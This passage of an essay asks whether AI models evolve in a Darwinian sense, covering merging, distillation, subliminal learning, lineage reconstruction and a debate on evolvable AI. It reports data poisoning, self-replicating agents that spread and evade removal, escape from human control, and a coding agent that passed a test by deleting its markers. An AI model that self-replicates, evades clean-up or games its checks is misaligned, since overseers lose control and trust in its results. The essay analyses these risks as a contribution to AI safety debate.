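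The similarity analysis also covers only fine-tuning. It leaves out adapters and compressed versions, which rarely have offspring, and merged models, which have more than one parent. Laufer and colleagues omitted merges so that every family would form a tree, so their results can't show how often lines of descent rejoin.

### Merging and blending

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights, which looks like pure blending inheritance. If training one parent on a skill changed a weight that stayed the same in the other, the merged model keeps half of the change. If only one of ten parents has the change, the merged model keeps a tenth. But a network's behaviour depends on its weights in complicated ways, so half the change doesn't necessarily produce half the skill.

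Gilestro tested merging with adapters that specialized in list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. On easy tasks, the merged model did better overall than any of the three specialists. With a base model of half a billion weights, it answered 65% of questions correctly, and the best specialist answered 59%. With a base of seven billion weights, the scores were 87% and 81%. Here merging worked more like sexual reproduction, which can combine useful genes from different parents in one descendant.

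On hard tasks, however, the merged model made by averaging the larger model's three specialists scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping all three intact and sending each question to the right one scored 50%, so averaging had evidently diluted their skills. Blending is therefore a real problem for merged models, though its severity depends on how much of a specialized skill survives at reduced strength. Developers can avoid it by keeping the specialists separate, or by making several merges and keeping the best.

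Repeated merging can be much worse. Gilestro ran three lineages of language models for six generations, and each lineage gradually learned the same six skills. Lineages that never merged reached an average accuracy of 80%. Those that had to merge with a contemporary in each generation kept up for three generations, then fell from 65% to 27%. When merges that did worse than the unchanged parent could be rejected, the lineages finished at 79%, and by the end every merge was being rejected.

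This experiment had inheritance but no selection between lineages. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the lowest-scoring lineage with a descendant of the best after each generation. This hardly changed the final results for lineages that never merged or could refuse to merge, probably because every lineage eventually learned all six skills.

Merging also joins separate lines of descent, which critics such as Kroeber considered typical of culture and foreign to organisms. But not all models can merge successfully. Suppose one model has learned to answer questions with "yes" or "no", and another to answer the same questions with "1" or "2". A merged model can't follow both conventions, so some of its answers will be wrong by at least one parent's standards. Gilestro found that such conflicts can ruin a merge between models that each work well. In small image classifiers, accuracy after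 merging fell from 97% to 3% as the share of conflicting labels rose.

Long separation alone did no such harm. Gilestro trained pairs of classifiers apart for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training, teaching each one categories that the other lacked. Each classifier scored about 50% alone, but the average of the two scored 95.5%. So models can have something like the barriers between species, but the barriers come from incompatible conventions rather than from distance. In a test of 39 pairs of language-model specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the parents disagreed on a larger share of questions (a correlation of 0.45), but the damage had no detectable relation to the distance between the parents' weights.

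But conflicting conventions don't fully explain why the lineages that had to merge collapsed. When Gilestro delayed the conflicting skills until the last two generations, accuracy began to collapse before those skills were introduced. Something else that builds up over the generations, such as the number of skills in each adapter, must also contribute to the collapse.

### Learning from another model's output

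In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them, so the student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, and the student's network may have a different design. Similarly, a builder can copy a finished boat without seeing its plans.

Rare abilities can easily disappear when AI systems learn from the outputs of earlier ones. Gilestro trained an image generator on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new generator only on the previous one's drawings. After 15 generations, only one kind was left. When real digits made up about 10% of each generation's training images, all 30 survived. Gilestro models such losses as a Wright–Fisher process in which the individuals are the training examples, not the AI systems. This describes how variants drift within one line of systems, but doesn't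 show that the systems compete.

Learning from several teachers doesn't necessarily preserve a rare ability. Suppose only one teacher in ten knows a rare word. A student who learns from one randomly chosen teacher has a 10% chance of getting the teacher who knows it. If the student instead learns from an equal mixture of all ten, that teacher is always included, but the word appears a tenth as often as it would in training text from that teacher alone. Gilestro shows that the word is equally likely to survive either way if it is so rare that a student would seldom see it more than once. More common words are more likely to survive with the mixture.

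A model's output can also transmit traits that nobody would notice in it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. For example, they told a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, which had nothing to do with cats, could acquire the same preference. A written instruction to one model could thus become part of another model's weights. The teacher passes our test for parenthood, because a teacher with a different favourite animal would have produced a different student.

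It is less clear how general this kind of inheritance is. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that it doesn't require them to share starting weights, training data, size or design. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the effect varied in strength with the trait and the task, and one model, Ministral, showed essentially none. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. So distillation can pass on hidden traits, but we shouldn't assume that it usually does.

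Shared training data makes parentage even harder to establish. Models now write some of the text on the web, and later models learn from it. A new model may therefore learn a little from thousands of earlier ones, as a potter may draw on a hundred half-remembered pots, and removing any one of them would usually make no difference. Particular traits can be exceptions. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to give models a rare behaviour, whether the models had 600 million weights or 13 billion, even though the larger ones were trained on twenty times as much data. An earlier model that wrote those documents would be a parent of that behaviour but would contribute almost nothing to the rest of the new model.

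### Working out a model's ancestry

The ancestry of AI models should be easier to trace than that of hammers, because a developer can record exactly which files went into a new model. But on sites such as Hugging Face these records are voluntary, and nobody checks them systematically. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to recover family trees without using these records or the models' weights.

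One method of inferring descent between models uses a trace that fine-tuning leaves behind. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, and its descendants inherit some of that increase. Suppose models A and B both assign unusually high probability to a set of mathematics answers, but only B also does so for a set of summaries. B is then more likely to be A's child than its parent. Similarity alone can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

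Ogawa and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models. When they had the actual training examples, the version they recommend identified the correct parent 74% of the time, the other version 84%, and a simpler method based on similar output 62%. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, the recommended version fell to 56%, the other version to 50%, and the simpler method to 51%, so without the training examples the new method had little or no advantage over the simpler one.

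Weights are much better evidence of ancestry, but companies often keep them secret. Ogawa and colleagues measured the distance between models' weights and recovered every link in all 25 trees, though not which end of each link was the parent. The trees were small and simple compared with those on Hugging Face, and the researchers included every model in the family. They also supplied the method with the identity of the original ancestor and the tasks the developers might have used. They left out merged models because the method assigns exactly one parent to each model apart from the original ancestor.

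## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

A complete family tree of AI models would show where each model came from, but not why some models had descendants and others had none. On sites such as Hugging Face, a model usually has descendants directly because people chose to build on it. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks nevertheless argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, they differ in how well they do, and developers keep and copy some systems' features more than others'. He expects competition between companies and between countries to drive this process.

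Lewontin's conditions don't restrict who or what does the selecting, so Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection. He is right that AI development can meet the conditions either way. But meeting them doesn't show that AI systems evolve on their own, because pigeons bred by people meet them too.

### How far AI is from a paradigm case

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that these conditions are minimal and think AI development is far from Godfrey-Smith's paradigm cases. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most new variants come from engineers, who can make large changes or start from scratch. Improvements also cross lineages, since a company can adopt a rival's technique in its next model. Above all, people decide which systems to develop, release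 and abandon.

Selection can still operate when variants borrow from one another, as it does in bacteria that exchange genes. But borrowing makes whole models worse candidates for Darwinian individuals, because a technique can spread without the model it came from. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's remark that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems. If so, training procedures might form a better Darwinian population than the models they produce.

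Design is a more serious problem. It leaves more for selection to explain when engineers often disagree or turn out to be wrong. We would need to know how many versions a developer tries and rejects for each one it keeps, and how much better the kept version is than the average.

But human control over reproduction doesn't seem to make a population less paradigmatic. A pigeon inherits its parents' traits just as reliably in a loft as in the wild, and whether a breeder lets it mate can depend on its own traits, such as the shape of its beak. Breeding can also build up large changes over many generations. Boudry and Friederich follow Dennett in treating evolution as less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. This makes sense if the agents also design the variants, but a breeder might only choose among variants that arose without her help.

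### Domesticated but not necessarily safe

Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI systems to domesticated animals. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. A domesticated population that regains control of its reproduction has gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated by this criterion. GPT-4 didn't give rise to GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Developers sometimes use evolutionary algorithms, which generate variants and keep the best, but people still decide whether to run them and what to do with the results.

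A domesticated system can still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeding can also have results that nobody wanted, because breeders control which organisms reproduce but not every trait they pass on. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

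### An experiment with bankrupt agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In every round they all received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

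Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's prompt for a new agent. Claude had instructions to introduce variation but no information about the market. The agents received no feedback and no information about how they earned money. In a third, neutral condition, the software replaced two randomly chosen agents each round with offspring of randomly chosen parents.

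| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No selection | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

These are averages over ten runs. The rise in accuracy without selection was not statistically significant, but it may mean that rewriting tends to produce prompts that encourage more careful work. That effect would be transformation in the Price equation, and it could also explain some of the improvement in the market with fines, though it would probably be smaller there than in the neutral runs, where more than twice as many agents were replaced each round. In the market that charged for tokens, selection must have been strong enough to overcome any such tendency. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a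 single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

Selecting for short answers unintentionally bred agents that were bad at arithmetic. A model is more likely to get a hard sum right if it writes out its working, so accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Prompts in the last rounds contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

The prompts formed a Darwinian population, but they hardly evolved on their own, since the researchers had written the rules by which the software chose parents. The result is closer to Darwin's unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. The result also depended on customers who paid for answers without checking them. Pilgrim and colleagues note that inaccurate agents would probably do worse where somebody checks the work, though in some kinds of work nobody can or does.

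### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in PNAS about what they call evolvable AI. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, these are AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

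An ecosystem scenario would require AI systems that copy themselves with heritable differences and have somewhere to run and something to compete for. According to a passage quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they must also be complex enough for evolution to make them more complex. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this threshold may matter more than human-level intelligence, since viruses evolve without any intelligence.

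Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, was a small-scale example of an ecosystem scenario. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which ones would reproduce, and parasites evolved that exploited other programs. But Tierra ran in a closed environment, so people can control whether a population exists without controlling which of its members reproduce.

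The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and uses a language model to produce a modified version of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that systems of this kind are getting closer to an ecosystem scenario, because the agents also improve their ability to modify themselves. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in two sets of coding tests that people chose. He seems right that this is still breeding, because people set the standard that the AI-produced variants have to meet.

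The breeder is harder to identify when anyone can download and alter a model. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry compares it to crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. He is right that selection by many breeders isn't blind. But a population with thousands of breeders can change in a direction none of them chose, even if a person approves every copy. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that the organizations that develop and deploy AI may mediate selection, and their model of human and AI populations leaves this out.

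Müller and his co-authors also argue that domestication worked because breeders selected animals and plants for traits that didn't affect people's control over them, such as the taste of milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could reduce that control. Boudry answers that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But chess is weak evidence about systems selected for programming skill, because finding weaknesses in other people's software might help a program copy itself, while playing chess well doesn't.

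If AI systems did start to reproduce without permission, attempts to remove them could make them harder to remove. Suppose 10,000 ordinary copies of an agent are running on other people's computers, along with 10 copies with a change that makes them harder to find. A clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the others, leaving 100 and 5. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate, the harder-to-find copies will have gone from 0.1% of the total to about 5%, and a second clean-up with the same removal rates would raise their share to about 71%. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* compares this effect to antibiotic resistance, and reports that the paper it describes recommends complete, centralized human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

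Boudry accepts the comparison but expects an arms race rather than a permanent victory for either side. Some computer viruses already alter their own code, and defenders have been adapting to them for decades. But those viruses don't redesign themselves after working out how a defence operates, as a capable AI system might.

### The exchange in PNAS

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed the arguments of his earlier essay. He agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat but thought the April paper overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry*.

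They argued that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure, and can't select against a failure that never appears. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This supports his claim that AI remains domesticated, but it doesn't show that tests would catch rare failures, and his own example of poisonous potatoes makes the worry about them more plausible.

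Müller and colleagues also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They said this behavior was not yet a result of evolution but could lead to it. Boudry's comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't rebut this evidence, because a system can reproduce without training its successor. But selection could act on the copies only if they had heritable differences, perhaps in their instructions or notes, and lasted long enough for those differences to matter.

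The April paper asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew the possible routes to a pandemic in advance and could have regulated them more strictly. Both sides treat present AI as mostly bred, but they disagree about how easily that could change.

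### When AI systems design their successors

AI systems could also become the breeders, a possibility that the breeder and ecosystem scenarios leave out. They already produce some of the variation. In the arithmetic market, Claude wrote all 1,751 evolved prompts. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine modify their own code, as does AIDE², another research agent, described in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. The same paper points to the scale on which AI can search. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had reached it in 88 hours by building on one another's promising results. They were searching for a proof, but the same search methods could be used to design new agents.

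In these examples, AI systems do much of the designing, but people still choose the problem and decide what counts as success. Boudry and Friederich consider the human role more important, but add that AI systems could eventually take it over too and plan their own evolution according to explicit criteria. Such systems would have escaped human control, but their evolution would be no more blind than dog breeding. If they were good at predicting which changes would work, selection would explain less of their improvement than it does now.

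This also clarifies the claim that AI could evolve faster than organisms. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and his co-authors expect AI systems to inherit acquired improvements and to improve themselves by design instead of waiting for random mutations. Both would speed up descent with modification, but not natural selection itself.

### Selection, learning and search compared

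*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares these ways of improving in a mathematical model. Each individual chooses one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In each generation, the same action succeeds for everyone, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. If *a* succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose *a*. A lineage whose members all chose *a* would die out the first time *b* succeeded.

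If *a* succeeds with probability *p* but a lineage's members choose it with probability *f*, the lineage's expected growth per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls short of the best possible by

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

In the main example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has an *f* of 0.6, and the rest still have 0.4. Their shortfall is 0.081, so the well-adapted lineage gains on them by about 8% per generation. The table shows how long the population takes, on average, to remove 99% of its shortfall:

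| Mechanism | How the badly adapted lineage changes | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | It doesn't change, so it has to be outgrown | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | It also tries one change, which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | It tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

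The shortfall depends roughly on the square of the gap, so removing 99% of it means closing about 90% of the gap. Learners who close a tenth of the remaining gap each generation need 22 generations to do this. Selection has to raise the well-adapted lineage from 1 in 10,000 to about nine tenths of the population. If that lineage had started at one in a million, selection would need about 57 more generations. If it hadn't existed, learning would still have worked, but selection could have done nothing because the model has no mutation.

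Selection continues under all the mechanisms, but it has almost no effect once the badly adapted lineage can learn. With the numbers in the example, the well-adapted lineage never reaches 0.5% of the population under Lamarckian evolution, because the others catch up before it can spread. Nearly all the improvement comes from changes within a lineage, as it did with the fishers who improved their hooks by experiment.

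The speed of learning and search generously assumes that every change is in the right direction, whereas real engineers make some changes that turn out to be harmful. The ranking also depends on how well individuals learn. If they closed only 1% of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian population would need 223 generations, more than the Darwinian one. When an agent tries ten variants, sorting accounts for less than half of what search achieves, because a single variant closes a quarter of the gap on average and the best of ten closes about 45%.

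"Agent-directed" is also a rather strong term for what happens in the model, because the agent decides only how many variants to try. An outside evaluator picks the best one, much as a pigeon breeder chooses which chicks to keep.

The evaluator can also be wrong. If it favours an *f* of 0.55 when the best value is 0.6, the agent approaches 0.55 just as quickly, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Natural selection would still favour the well-adapted lineage, but by only about 0.5% per generation, so that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. People set the standard and controlled reproduction in the Darwin Gödel Machine but still didn't get what they wanted, because one agent got a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

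### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI is evolving may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems meet the minimal conditions | Identifiable parents, heritable differences, and signs that these differences affect how often people or software copy the systems |
| AI systems are paradigm Darwinian individuals | Faithful inheritance over many generations, small changes that usually have small effects, and long series of improvements that come from sorting rather than design |
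| The evolution of AI escapes human direction | Systems that keep reproducing and changing when nobody has approved it and people can't stop them |

The evidence for the first claim is good. The arithmetic market met the minimal conditions by design, and fine-tuned models probably meet them outside the laboratory. The second claim is much more doubtful, because engineers design many of the changes and people often copy something other than a whole model. Neither side in the PNAS exchange said that the third had already happened.

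Models that people copy for their clear documentation may meet the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population without being anything like a paradigm case. Even a paradigm case doesn't necessarily evolve on its own, since pigeons are one and their breeders direct their evolution.

Loss of control also doesn't imply evolution. A computer virus that always copies itself exactly can spread out of control without evolving. A single AI system that keeps rewriting itself could escape human direction without belonging to a population, just as the family bakery improved its recipes without reproducing. Looking for loss of control only where evolution is most Darwinian would miss such cases. And even where people control reproduction, they may not be getting the traits they intended.

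In a second letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether each AI deployment can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and pass to later versions, whether it has a source of variation, whether anything selects among the variants, and whether it has access to resources such as cloud computers. They also want developers to keep lineage records, which would provide the evidence of parentage that sites such as Hugging Face often lack.

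The questions about persistence, variation and selection test for the minimal conditions, while those about new instances and access to resources help show whether the system could escape. None of the five measures how faithfully improvements pass from one generation to the next, or how much of the improvement comes from selection. A deployment could therefore have all five properties and still be a poor Darwinian population. Rana and Singh also cite an agent that revises its own prompt and memory during one continuous run. This shows only that an agent can change. The agent would become a lineage if other agents started from its revised prompt and memory.
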